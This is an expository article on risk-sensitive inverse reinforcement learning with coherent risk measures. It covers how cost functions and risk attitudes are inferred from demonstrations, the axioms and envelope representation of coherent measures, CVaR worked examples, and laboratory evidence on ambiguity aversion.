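# Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning with coherent risk measures

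## Learning costs from behaviour, and the assumption of risk neutrality

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. A learner observes a demonstrator, usually a person performing a task, and searches for a cost function under which the observed behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Most methods also assume that the demonstrator minimises the average cost regardless of how widely costs vary around it, which economists call risk neutrality. Risk-sensitive IRL drops this assumption. It uses the observed behaviour to infer both the cost function and the risk measure, which is the rule the demonstrator uses to turn an uncertain cost into a single number. Since 2017, one line of work has taken this rule from the family of coherent risk measures, which came out of operations research and has shaped the modern theory of financial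 risk.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of learning costs from behaviour to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control policies could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost. In the 1970s, economists took up the similar problem of inferring utility functions from observed choices. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem into machine learning, partly as a way to model human and animal behaviour. Two years later, Ng and Russell formalised it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

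One practical reason to learn costs from behaviour is that people find them hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, the kerb, pedestrians and a mild preference for the middle lane. Both could drive competently, but they doubted that they could put numbers on these trade-offs, whereas showing a learner how to drive is much easier.

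### Decisions with uncertain costs

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state $s$ (the positions and speeds of two cars, say), the demonstrator takes an action $a$ (braking this hard), and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on the route by which the world got there. Each step incurs a cost $C(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later costs count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives an action for every state, or a probability for each available action. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, whose total cost is

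$$Z=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,C(s_t,a_t).$$

Roboticists often write the same process with the randomness as a separate input, $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k,w_k)$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the control (their word for the action) and $w$ is a disturbance that the demonstrator does not choose. For someone following another car, the disturbance is whatever the car in front does next. In the simplest case, $w$ takes one of $L$ values, with probabilities $p(1),\dots,p(L)$.

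Because of the disturbances, $Z$ is a random quantity even when the policy is fixed. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing among probability distributions over costs, and the demonstrator needs some way to rank them. A risk-neutral demonstrator ranks them by the expected value $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ alone. (Much of the literature speaks of maximising rewards; a cost is a reward with its sign reversed, and the formulas here use costs.)

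### The inverse problem and its many answers

In the inverse problem, the learner is given the trajectories and typically the dynamics, but not the cost $C$. To keep the search manageable, researchers usually write the cost as a weighted sum of features, $C(s,a)=c^\top\phi(s,a)$. The features $\phi$ are measurable, such as "has just hit another car" or "is in the middle lane", and the unknown weights $c$ measure how much each feature matters to the demonstrator.

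Abbeel and Ng's method shows what this form buys, and where risk neutrality comes in. If the demonstrator cares about expected cost, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Z\mid\pi]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c^\top\phi(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]=c^\top\mu(\pi),$$

where $\mu(\pi)$, the vector of feature expectations, records how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average. The weights come out in front because expectation is linear. So a learner that finds a policy with nearly the same feature expectations as the demonstrator will do nearly as well in expected cost, whatever the true weights are (within a bound on their size), and never has to identify them. The guarantee covers the average and nothing else. A driver who arrives one minute late on every trip and a driver who arrives ten minutes late on one trip in ten have the same expected lateness, and feature matching treats them as interchangeable.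 A passenger with a train to catch would not.

Observed behaviour does not determine the weights uniquely. A cost of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Multiplying a cost function by a positive number also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and proposed choosing, among the functions that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This rule breaks ties between the functions, but the behaviour itself provides no evidence for it.

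Cao and colleagues measured the size of the gap for demonstrators who randomise in a particular way (the entropy-regularised model described below). Take the observed policy $\pi$ and any function $J$ of the state whatsoever. Then the cost

$$C(s,a)=-\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+J(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,J(s')$$

produces exactly that policy, with $J$ as the (regularised) cost still to come from each state and $\lambda$ as the strength of the randomising. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions the cost table has $nk$ entries, while the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves $n$ numbers free. Observing the same person under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, closes the gap up to an additive constant.

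Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for the standard models of a demonstrator, the ambiguity is harmless if the learner uses the inferred function in the environment where it learned it, but is not guaranteed to be harmless in a new one. This is a problem because transfer is a large part of the reason for inferring a cost. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that a slight change in the noise of the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the objective behind the policy carries over.

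### Two models of a demonstrator

To get from behaviour to costs, a learner needs a model of how costs produce behaviour. The simplest is exact optimality. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally ever after:

$$Q^*(s,a)=C(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

An exactly optimal demonstrator takes an action with the lowest $Q^*$ in every state. Uncertainty enters the formula only through the sum over $s'$, which is an expectation over the next state, so a crash with a one-in-a-thousand chance counts for a thousandth of its cost.

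People make mistakes, and a single suboptimal action would contradict this model outright. The Boltzmann model allows for error by making cheap actions likely and expensive ones unlikely:

$$\Pr(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(-\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(-\beta Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

The probability of an action falls exponentially with its cost. With $\beta=1$ and two actions costing 1 and 2, the demonstrator takes the lower-cost one about 73 per cent of the time. Raising $\beta$ moves the model towards exact optimality, and lowering it moves the model towards random choice. A Boltzmann demonstrator is still risk-neutral, because its choice probabilities depend on $Q^*$, which is an expected cost.

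The same exponential form follows from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the least committed distribution consistent with the data. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied this principle to whole paths in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, so that a path's probability falls exponentially with its total cost. They fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The path model differs from the action-by-action Boltzmann model when routes branch. If there are three equally good routes and two share their first turning, the path model gives each route a probability of one third, while the Boltzmann model gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each.

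The road network in the taxi study was deterministic, so each action had only one possible outcome. Where outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 model favours risk. It weights an action by the expected value of $\exp(-Z)$, and a fall in cost raises $\exp(-Z)$ more than an equal rise in cost lowers it. Suppose one action costs 2 for certain and another costs 0 or 4 with equal probability. The Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$ gives each action a probability of one half, because their expected costs are equal. The 2008 model gives the uncertain action a probability of about 79 per cent. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describe the 2008 model as implying risk-seeking behaviour in stochastic environments, and recommend its successor, which Ziebart also developed.

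In maximum *causal* entropy IRL, the successor to maximum entropy IRL, the demonstrator minimises expected cost minus a bonus for randomising between actions. Only randomness in the demonstrator's own choices earns the bonus, so the demonstrator gains nothing by seeking uncertain outcomes. The model is therefore risk-neutral again, with an explicit expectation over the next state. Gleave and Toyer called maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of IRL, and researchers still build on it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for example, starts from the same principle.

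### Curved costs or reweighted probabilities

Decision theorists have two main ways to describe a person who avoids gambles. In expected utility theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern set out in 1944, the person minimises $\mathbb{E}[D(Z)]$, where the disutility $D$ rises more and more steeply as the cost $Z$ grows. The other approach transforms the probabilities instead of the costs, giving bad outcomes more weight than their actual probability.

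Suppose a driver can take a slow road that always costs 2, or a fast road that costs nothing with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The fast road costs 1 on average, yet the driver takes the slow one. This choice alone can't distinguish between two explanations. The driver may be minimising the expected squared cost, which is $2^2=4$ for the slow road and $0.1\times 10^2=10$ for the fast one. Or the driver may be treating the bad outcome as if its probability were 0.3, which raises the fast road's expected cost to 3, above the slow road's 2.

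If an unavoidable toll of 100 is added to both roads, the expected squared costs become 10,404 for the slow road and 10,210 for the fast one, so a driver with squared disutility switches to the fast road. A driver who reweights probabilities compares 102 with 103 and stays on the slow road. The toll doesn't change the choice of a driver with exponential disutility, but dividing every cost by ten does. The reweighting driver's choice stays the same in that case too. Curvature in the disutility ties a person's caution to the absolute size of the stakes. As a result, even slight caution about moderate costs implies absurdly strong caution about large ones, as a theorem of Rabin's showed in 2000.

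### Inferring the cost and the risk measure at once

Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, proposed building the second kind of caution into IRL. They motivate this with a 1961 experiment of Ellsberg's. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. People offered $10 for drawing red prefer the first urn, and they still prefer it when the $10 is for drawing black. Because there are only two possible payoffs, no utility function for money can explain both choices. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can explain them either, since red and black would each need a probability below one half. A person who considers a range of mixtures and judges each bet by the worst one for that bet will make both choices. Decision theorists call uncertainty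 about the probabilities themselves "ambiguity" and reserve "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known.

In the model of Majumdar and colleagues, the demonstrator minimises $\rho(Z)$ instead of $\mathbb{E}[Z]$. The learner knows only that the risk measure $\rho$ is coherent, meaning that it is the worst expected cost over some set of probability distributions. The demonstrator is risk-neutral if this set contains only the true distribution, and considers only the worst case if it contains every distribution. The learner must find both the set and the feature weights. The demonstrator must know how the system responds and which disturbances can occur, but need not know their probabilities.

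Majumdar and colleagues described this as the first attempt at IRL with general risk models of this kind. The new part was leaving the form of the risk attitude open. Neuroeconomists had already fitted risk attitudes to choices, and in the same year Ratliff and Mazumdar, in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017), recovered the parameters of a risk attitude whose form they had fixed beforehand. Majumdar and colleagues also use "expected utility" to mean plain expected cost, and call it a special case of the coherent model. Expected cost is a special case, but expected utility with a curved utility function generally is not.

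*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, the extended version by Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), keeps the two separate. It also adds a convergence proof for single decisions and a treatment of demonstrators who plan through several disturbances in a row. For these demonstrators, Singh and colleagues return to the Boltzmann form and make the probability of a control sequence $u$ proportional to $\exp(-\beta\,\tau(u))$, where $\tau(u)$, the risk-adjusted cost of the sequence, replaces $Q^*$. Both papers report tests on ten people in a driving simulator, in which the approach gave better predictions than a risk-neutral model.

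A robot could use the result to predict a person, imitate them, or act on their behalf. Prediction, which an autonomous car needs when it shares a road with human drivers, requires a model that holds up in situations the robot has not yet seen that person face, including rare and dangerous ones, where a wrong assumption about caution does the most harm. Imitation requires only reproducing the behaviour, and Skalse and Abate point out that the inferred preferences then need not be the true ones. Acting on someone's behalf is the most demanding use, because the robot will face choices that the person never demonstrated and must weigh them as that person would. Here it helps to represent the cost and the risk measure separately because, as Singh and colleagues explain, someone may bring the same attitude to risk to a new task with different costs, or keep the same costs while their attitude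 to risk changes.

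## Coherent risk measures and the set of probabilities behind them

Risk-sensitive IRL requires only that the demonstrator's risk measure be coherent. In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues examined the rules that exchanges and regulators use to make traders guard against losses. They proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent.

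### The four axioms

Let $Z$ and $Z'$ be two uncertain costs that depend on the same random events. The first axiom, monotonicity, is that if $Z\le Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z)\le\rho(Z')$. For example, if keeping a long gap behind the car in front has no higher cost than keeping a short one, whatever that car does, then the long gap cannot count as riskier.

Translation invariance means that $\rho(Z+a)=\rho(Z)+a$ for any constant $a$. An unavoidable toll of 100 adds 100 to the risk of every route, so it doesn't change which route has the lowest risk.

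Positive homogeneity means $\rho(\lambda Z)=\lambda\rho(Z)$ for any $\lambda\ge 0$. A bet at double the stakes is twice as risky, and a choice between bets does not depend on whether the person counts in pounds or pence. Multiplying a cost function by a positive number therefore leaves behaviour unchanged, as in risk-neutral IRL.

Subadditivity means that $\rho(Z+Z')\le\rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$. Bad luck on one investment may coincide with good luck on another, so the risk of holding both should be at most the sum of their separate risks. Given positive homogeneity, subadditivity is equivalent to convexity, so, for example, the risk of an equal mix of two costs is at most the average of their risks.

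Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues criticize subadditivity in *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?*. They show that when a regulator imposes it on capital requirements, a merger can increase the risk that losses exceed the capital. Their objection is about protecting the people who bear the uncovered losses. A model of one person's choices should instead be judged by whether people behave as the axioms imply, which is an experimental question.

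### Value-at-risk and the average of the tail

Value-at-risk (VaR), which financial regulations adopted as a standard, is the smallest number that the cost exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z:\Pr(Z>z)\le\alpha\}.$$

VaR is not subadditive. Suppose a lorry must cross two bridges. Each independently has a 4 per cent chance of being shut, and each closure costs 100. At $\alpha=0.05$ the VaR of each bridge is 0, because its cost exceeds 0 only 4 per cent of the time. But the chance of at least one closure is $1-0.96^2=0.0784$, so the VaR of the whole route is 100. VaR also ignores the size of the costs beyond its threshold, so the VaR of each bridge would still be 0 if a closure cost a million.

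Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes. For one bridge, the worst 5 per cent consists of the 4 per cent in which it is shut and another 1 per cent in which it is open, so the CVaR is $0.04\times100/0.05=80$. For the route, the worst 5 per cent consists of the 0.16 per cent in which both bridges are shut and 4.84 per cent in which only one is shut, so the CVaR is 103.2. This is less than the sum for the two bridges, $80+80=160$, which is consistent with subadditivity.

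The bridge calculation counted some of the open-bridge outcomes as part of the tail and left the rest out. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, showed that this splitting is essential when costs take only a few values. (They label CVaR by a confidence level, so their 0.95 is $\alpha=0.05$ here.) Consider a driver following another car. The driver's cost is 0 if the car in front keeps its speed (probability 0.7), 2 if it brakes gently (0.2) and 10 if it brakes hard (0.1). The expected cost is 1.4. At $\alpha=0.2$, the worst fifth of outcomes contains all of the hard braking and half of the gentle braking, so

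$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2}(Z)=\frac{0.1\times10+0.1\times2}{0.2}=6.$$

The VaR at this level is 2. Averaging every cost of at least 2 would give 4.67, and averaging only the costs above 2 would give 10. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that neither average is coherent. The bridges are a counterexample for the first, which is 4 for each bridge alone but 102 for the route. Splitting also makes CVaR change smoothly with $\alpha$. In the car-following example, VaR jumps from 2 to 10 as $\alpha$ falls past 0.1, while CVaR rises gradually and reaches 10 by that point.

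Rockafellar and Uryasev also proved that CVaR is the answer to a small minimisation problem:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_m\Big\{m+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-m,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

One can think of $m$ as money the driver sets aside in advance, with any cost beyond it multiplied by $1/\alpha$. For the car-following cost with $\alpha=0.2$, setting aside nothing gives a total of $5\times1.4=7$, setting aside 2 gives $2+5\times0.1\times8=6$, and setting aside 10 gives 10. The lowest total, 6, is the CVaR, and the amount that achieves it, 2, is the VaR. The formula, which has no counterpart for VaR, is useful because a planner can search for the best action and the best $m$ at the same time, without working out where the tail begins for each action. If the cost is convex in the action, so is the combined problem, and with finitely many outcomes and linear costs it becomes a linear program.

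### Weighting the whole distribution

CVaR gives every outcome in the tail the same weight and ignores the rest. A driver who worries most about crashes but also cares about ordinary delays needs a more gradual weighting. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, studied weighted averages of the form

$$\rho_\phi(Z)=\int_0^1\phi(u)\,F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ is the $u$-quantile of the cost, so that $u$ near 1 means the worst outcomes. Acerbi proved that such an average is coherent if and only if the weights $\phi$ are non-negative, integrate to one and never fall as outcomes get worse. Measures that meet these conditions are spectral risk measures. Constant weights give the expected cost. Weights of $1/\alpha$ on the worst $\alpha$ share and zero elsewhere give CVaR, which Acerbi calls expected shortfall. VaR puts all its weight on a single quantile and none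 on anything worse, so it fails the last condition.

If the weights fall as the quantile rises, the risk of a sum of two costs can exceed the sum of their risks. This can happen when the costs rank two neighbouring events in opposite order. Adding the costs partly cancels their differences, which moves some of the total from the higher quantile to the lower one, where it carries more weight.

Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs. Giving half the weight to the expected cost and half to $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2}$ turns the car-following cost into $0.5\times1.4+0.5\times6=3.7$. The corresponding $\phi$ is a staircase, with height 0.5 over the best 80 per cent of outcomes and 3 over the worst 20 per cent. Conversely, any rising staircase comes apart into blocks that each cover the worst $\alpha$ share for some $\alpha$, and each block is a multiple of a CVaR. A smooth $\phi$ is the limit of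 finer and finer staircases. In general, if $\mu$ is the distribution of weight over levels, then

$$\rho_\phi(Z)=\int \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)\,d\mu(\alpha),\qquad \phi(u)=\int_{\alpha\ge1-u}\frac{d\mu(\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

Mixtures of this kind inherit coherence from CVaR because averaging preserves all four axioms.

Economists arrived at almost the same family from the theory of choice. Yaari's dual theory, published in 1987, transforms only the probabilities, and its criterion is now known as a distortion risk measure. For a non-negative cost it is

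$$\rho_g(Z)=\int_0^\infty g\big(\Pr(Z>z)\big)\,dz,$$

where the distortion $g$ rises from $g(0)=0$ to $g(1)=1$. With $g(u)=u$ this is the expected cost. CVaR corresponds to $g(u)=\min(u/\alpha,1)$. In the car-following example with $\alpha=0.2$, the cost exceeds any level between 0 and 2 with probability 0.3, which $g$ raises to 1, and any level between 2 and 10 with probability 0.1, which $g$ raises to 0.5. The integral is $2\times1+8\times0.5=6$, as before.

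A distortion measure is coherent exactly when $g$ is concave. Where $g$ has a slope, $\phi(u)=g'(1-u)$, so concavity is the same as Acerbi's condition that the weights never decrease. Coherent distortion measures are therefore the same as Acerbi's spectral measures, except for those that put positive weight on the worst outcome alone. Acerbi notes that Wang had published a strikingly similar theorem about insurance premiums before coherence appeared in financial mathematics. For robotics, *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) recommends a set of axioms that only distortion risk measures satisfy.

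Not all coherent risk measures are spectral. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) recounts that Kusuoka characterised spectral measures as the coherent measures with two further properties. First, they depend only on the probability distribution of the cost, not on which events cause it. Second, when two costs always rise and fall together, so that neither hedges the other, their risks add up. The first property rules out the choices in Ellsberg's urn experiment, because it ties the measure to a single estimate of the unknown urn's contents. A general coherent measure need not be tied to a single estimate, and the simplest example is the larger of a cost's expected values under two probability models.

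### The risk envelope

Artzner and colleagues proved that every coherent risk measure works in this way. With $L$ possible outcomes, $\rho$ is coherent if and only if there is a closed convex set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions such that

$$\rho(Z)=\max_{q\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_{i=1}^{L}q(i)\,Z(i).$$

The set $\mathcal{P}$ is the risk envelope.

This formula satisfies the axioms. Probabilities are non-negative, so raising the cost of an outcome cannot lower any of the expected values. They sum to one, so adding a constant to the cost adds the same constant to every expected value. Scaling the cost scales every expected value by the same factor. For a sum $Z+Z'$, the maximum uses one distribution for both costs, whereas the separate maxima can each use a different one, so the maximum for the sum cannot exceed the sum of the separate maxima. The converse starts from a coherent $\rho$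 and collects every distribution under which the expected value of $Z$ is at most $\rho(Z)$ for every cost $Z$. Because $\rho$ is convex, a separating-hyperplane argument shows that for each $Z$ some distribution in this collection gives an expected value of exactly $\rho(Z)$.

With three outcomes, one can draw the envelope. All the distributions over three outcomes form a triangle. In the car-following example, one corner represents certainty that the car in front will keep its speed, another that it will brake gently, and the third that it will brake hard. The true distribution, $p=(0.7,0.2,0.1)$, is a point near the "keeps its speed" corner. The envelope for expected cost is that single point. The envelope for CVaR contains every distribution that inflates no outcome's probability by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$:

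$$\mathcal{P}=\Big\{q:\ 0\le q(i)\le \tfrac{p(i)}{\alpha},\ \textstyle\sum_i q(i)=1\Big\}.$$

At $\alpha=0.2$ the only limit that matters is the one on hard braking, which can have a probability of at most 0.5. The envelope is the triangle with its "brakes hard" corner cut off halfway down. Its four corners have expected costs of 0, 2, 5 and 6, and the largest of these is the CVaR. The envelope grows as $\alpha$ falls:

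| Level $\alpha$ | Envelope | Distribution with the highest expected cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The single point $p$ | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | A parallelogram at the "keeps its speed" corner | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | The triangle without its "brakes hard" corner | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 6 |
| 0.1 or less | The whole triangle | (0, 0, 1) | 10 |

The half-and-half mixture of expected cost and $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2}$ has the same envelope as $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2}$, shrunk halfway towards $p$.

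Singh and colleagues assume that the envelope is a polytope, a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities on $q$. Expected cost is linear in $q$, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope, and the risk can be computed by comparing the expected costs at the finitely many corners. The assumption is not very restrictive, because a polytope with enough faces can approximate any closed convex set of distributions arbitrarily closely.

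### From choices to an envelope

The theorem turns an unknown rule for judging every conceivable uncertain cost into an unknown region of a triangle, or of its higher-dimensional counterpart. Observed choices then narrow down the region. Suppose the learner knows the costs and sees the driver accept the car-following cost of 0, 2 or 10 when a certain cost of 3 was available instead. Then $\rho(Z)\le3$, so every distribution in the envelope satisfies

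$$2q(2)+10q(3)\le3,$$

and the learner can discard the part of the triangle beyond that line. If the driver takes the certain cost instead, the envelope must contain at least one distribution on or beyond the line.

Each pattern of costs measures how far the envelope extends in one direction. If hard braking is the worst outcome in every observed choice, the learner finds out little about how far the envelope extends towards gentle braking. Varied situations therefore matter more than repetitions of the same one. The learner doesn't have to decide in advance whether the driver uses CVaR, another spectral measure or some other coherent measure, since each corresponds to a region of the same triangle. The learner also doesn't need the true distribution $p$, because it doesn't appear in the inequality.

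A large envelope has two possible interpretations. The driver may know the probabilities and deliberately overweight the bad outcomes, or may be unsure of the probabilities and plan for the worst plausible ones. Singh and colleagues consider it an advantage that one model covers both. They compare their model with Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 model of ambiguity aversion, in which a person judges each option by its worst expected utility over a set of distributions. But you can't tell from the envelope alone which interpretation is right. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) separates the two interpretations by nesting two coherent measures, one for random costs and one for uncertainty about the probabilities. In its example, a policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5 per cent without knowing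 the income distribution. The inner measure is a CVaR at level 0.05 over people, and the outer one is a CVaR at level 0.5 over the possible distributions.

### Coherence without caution

The four axioms do not guarantee risk aversion. If the true distribution $p$ lies in the envelope, the risk of any cost is at least its expected value under $p$, so the person never prefers a gamble to incurring its expected cost for certain. If $p$ lies outside the envelope, a hyperplane separates the two, and one of its normal vectors gives a cost whose risk is below its expected value under $p$.

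A driver whose envelope is the single point $(0.9,0.08,0.02)$ satisfies all four axioms. This driver puts the car-following cost at 0.36, although its true average is 1.4, and so prefers it to a certain cost of 1. An observer who knows $p$ would see the driver as risk-seeking, but the driver could equally be risk-neutral and too optimistic about other drivers.

The envelopes of CVaR and the other spectral measures always contain $p$, but the general model doesn't require this. Singh and colleagues assume only that the envelope is a polytope inside the set of all distributions, so the range they describe, from risk-neutral to worst-case, doesn't cover envelopes that exclude $p$. To guarantee risk aversion, a learner must add the constraint $p\in\mathcal{P}$, which requires knowing $p$.

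### Two familiar criteria that are not coherent

Engineers and investors often penalise variance by minimising $\mathbb{E}[Z]+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)$. This criterion fails monotonicity. A coin toss between costs of 0 and 10 is never worse than a certain cost of 10, yet with $\lambda=0.5$ it scores $5+0.5\times25=17.5$ against 10, so minimising the criterion selects the certain cost. The criterion also fails positive homogeneity and subadditivity, because doubling a cost quadruples its variance. Replacing the variance with the standard deviation restores these two properties but not monotonicity, since a small chance of avoiding the cost can still increase the penalty by more than it lowers the average.

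Entropic risk, $\tfrac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta Z}]$, is the criterion of a person with exponential disutility. It is monotone and translation invariant, but not positively homogeneous. With $\theta=0.5$, the fast road from the earlier example (10 with probability 0.1, otherwise nothing) has an entropic risk of about 5.5, compared with 2 for the slow road. If every cost is a tenth as large, the risks are about 0.13 and 0.2, and the driver switches to the fast road. Entropic risk is also not subadditive, because adding the fast road's cost to itself gives a risk of about 15.4, more than twice 5.5.

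Entropic risk also has a form that involves a set of distributions:

$$\tfrac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\theta Z}]=\max_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[Z]-\tfrac1\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, the relative entropy, measures how far $q$ departs from $p$. Instead of an envelope with a fixed boundary, there is a penalty that grows with the distance from $p$. Multiplying the costs by ten multiplies the expected cost by ten but leaves the penalty as it was, so the same person is close to risk-neutral when the stakes are small and close to worst-case when they are large.

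## Do people weigh risk as a coherent measure says?

Economists and psychologists have tested many of the four axioms' implications for how people choose, mostly with lotteries. The best-known success of coherent measures is in describing how people choose among bets with unknown odds.

### Ellsberg's urns and maxmin expected utility

In Ellsberg's urn problem, winning $10 is a cost of −10. A person who accepts the stated odds of the known urn assigns a risk of −5 to a bet on either colour there. For the unknown urn, the person considers every share of red balls from 30 to 70 per cent. The worst case is 30 per cent for a bet on red and 70 per cent for a bet on black. The expected cost in each case is −3, which is the risk of the bet. The known urn has the lower risk, so the person chooses it for both colours.

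A coherent risk measure can't produce the reverse pattern, in which someone accepts the stated odds of the known urn but prefers the unknown urn for both colours. Betting on both red and black wins $10 for certain, which has a risk of −10. By subadditivity, the risks of the two separate bets on the unknown urn must add up to at least −10, so they can't both be below −5.

Ellsberg's urns were originally a thought experiment. *The Descriptive and Predictive Adequacy of Theories of Decision Making Under Uncertainty/Ambiguity* (Hey, Lotito and Maffioletti, 2008) recounts that Ellsberg concluded by introspection that many people would make choices that no single set of probabilities could explain. Experiments with real money later confirmed this, but participants may have avoided the unknown urn, whichever colour won, because they suspected the experimenter of rigging it to save money.

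The coherent model has the same mathematical form as Gilboa and Schmeidler's model of ambiguity aversion, known as maxmin expected utility. A person with a utility function $u$ and a set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions chooses the option with the highest value of

$$\min_{q\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_q[u(-Z)].$$

If the utility function $u$ is linear, maxmin is the same as minimising the worst expected cost over $\mathcal{P}$. If $u$ is curved, the person's caution also depends on the size of the stakes. Evidence for maxmin therefore supports the idea of a set of distributions, but supports the coherent model as a whole only if utility is close to linear. Majumdar and colleagues cited a finding that maxmin outperformed various competing models in single decisions.

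### Comparing theories in the laboratory

Hey and colleagues used a Bingo Blower to remove the suspicion of rigging. This is a glass-sided box in which a fan keeps coloured table-tennis balls moving. Participants could see the balls but could count them only when there were few. The blower held 10, 20 or 40 balls, always in the ratio of two pink to three yellow to five blue. Each of the 48 participants answered 162 questions. Each question offered a choice between two lotteries, which assigned a loss of £10, a gain of £10 or a gain of £100 to each colour. At the end, each participant drew one question at random and played the lottery they had chosen for real money.

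Hey and colleagues fitted twelve models to each person separately. For maxmin expected utility, they estimated the utility of the middle prize and a minimum probability for each colour. The three minimums define a smaller triangle inside the triangle of all distributions, and this smaller triangle is a simple risk envelope.

On a criterion that penalises extra parameters, the best models were an early form of prospect theory, which weights each outcome by a distorted probability, and decision field theory, which is expected utility with larger errors when the two lotteries differ more. Maxmin expected utility did almost as well as ordinary expected utility. In the final analysis, two years later, the best models in aggregate were instead maxmin expected utility, its optimistic counterpart maxmax, and the alpha model, which averages the lowest and highest expected utility over the set. The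 success of maxmax is hard to reconcile with coherent measures, because a maxmax chooser judges every option by the most favourable distribution.

The experiment provides no evidence about monotonicity. Hey and colleagues started from 351 possible pairs of lotteries and left out those in which one lottery dominated the other.

Other comparisons have been less favorable to maxmin. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2014), in *An experimental test of prospect theory for predicting choice under ambiguity*, found that a later form of prospect theory predicted choices better than maxmin, maxmax and the alpha model. Hey and Pace (2014), in *The explanatory and predictive power of non two-stage-probability theories of decision making*, asked people to divide money between bets instead of choosing one, and concluded that some of the newer models, particularly the more sophisticated ones, were not a major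 improvement. Bleichrodt, Grant and Yang (2023) say that evidence on which model fits best is surprisingly scarce because most of the models rely on concepts that are hard to measure. In the existing comparisons, models that allow both ambiguity aversion and ambiguity seeking did better than models that allow only aversion. A person who accepts stated odds and has a coherent measure can show only aversion in Ellsberg's problem.

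### Why people refuse small bets

Many people turn down a coin toss that would lose them $10 or gain them $11. Expected utility theory can explain this only by a curved utility function, and Rabin showed in 2000 that such a curve can imply extreme aversion to larger bets. Suppose a person refuses the toss at every level of wealth. Then the next $11 must add no more utility than the last $10 did, so the value of an extra dollar falls to at most 10/11 of its previous level each time wealth grows by $21. Summing this series shows that no gain, however large, can add more utility than $231 valued at the person's current utility per dollar. The person must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $231 or gaining any sum at all. Rabin's tighter calculation lowers the loss to $100, a figure that Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) use to introduce the problem in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*.

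Reweighting probabilities avoids this difficulty. A person who treats the chance of losing as 0.53 instead of 0.5 turns down the $10 toss, since its expected cost becomes $0.53\times10-0.47\times11=0.13$. The same person accepts an even chance of losing $100 if the possible gain is at least $113.

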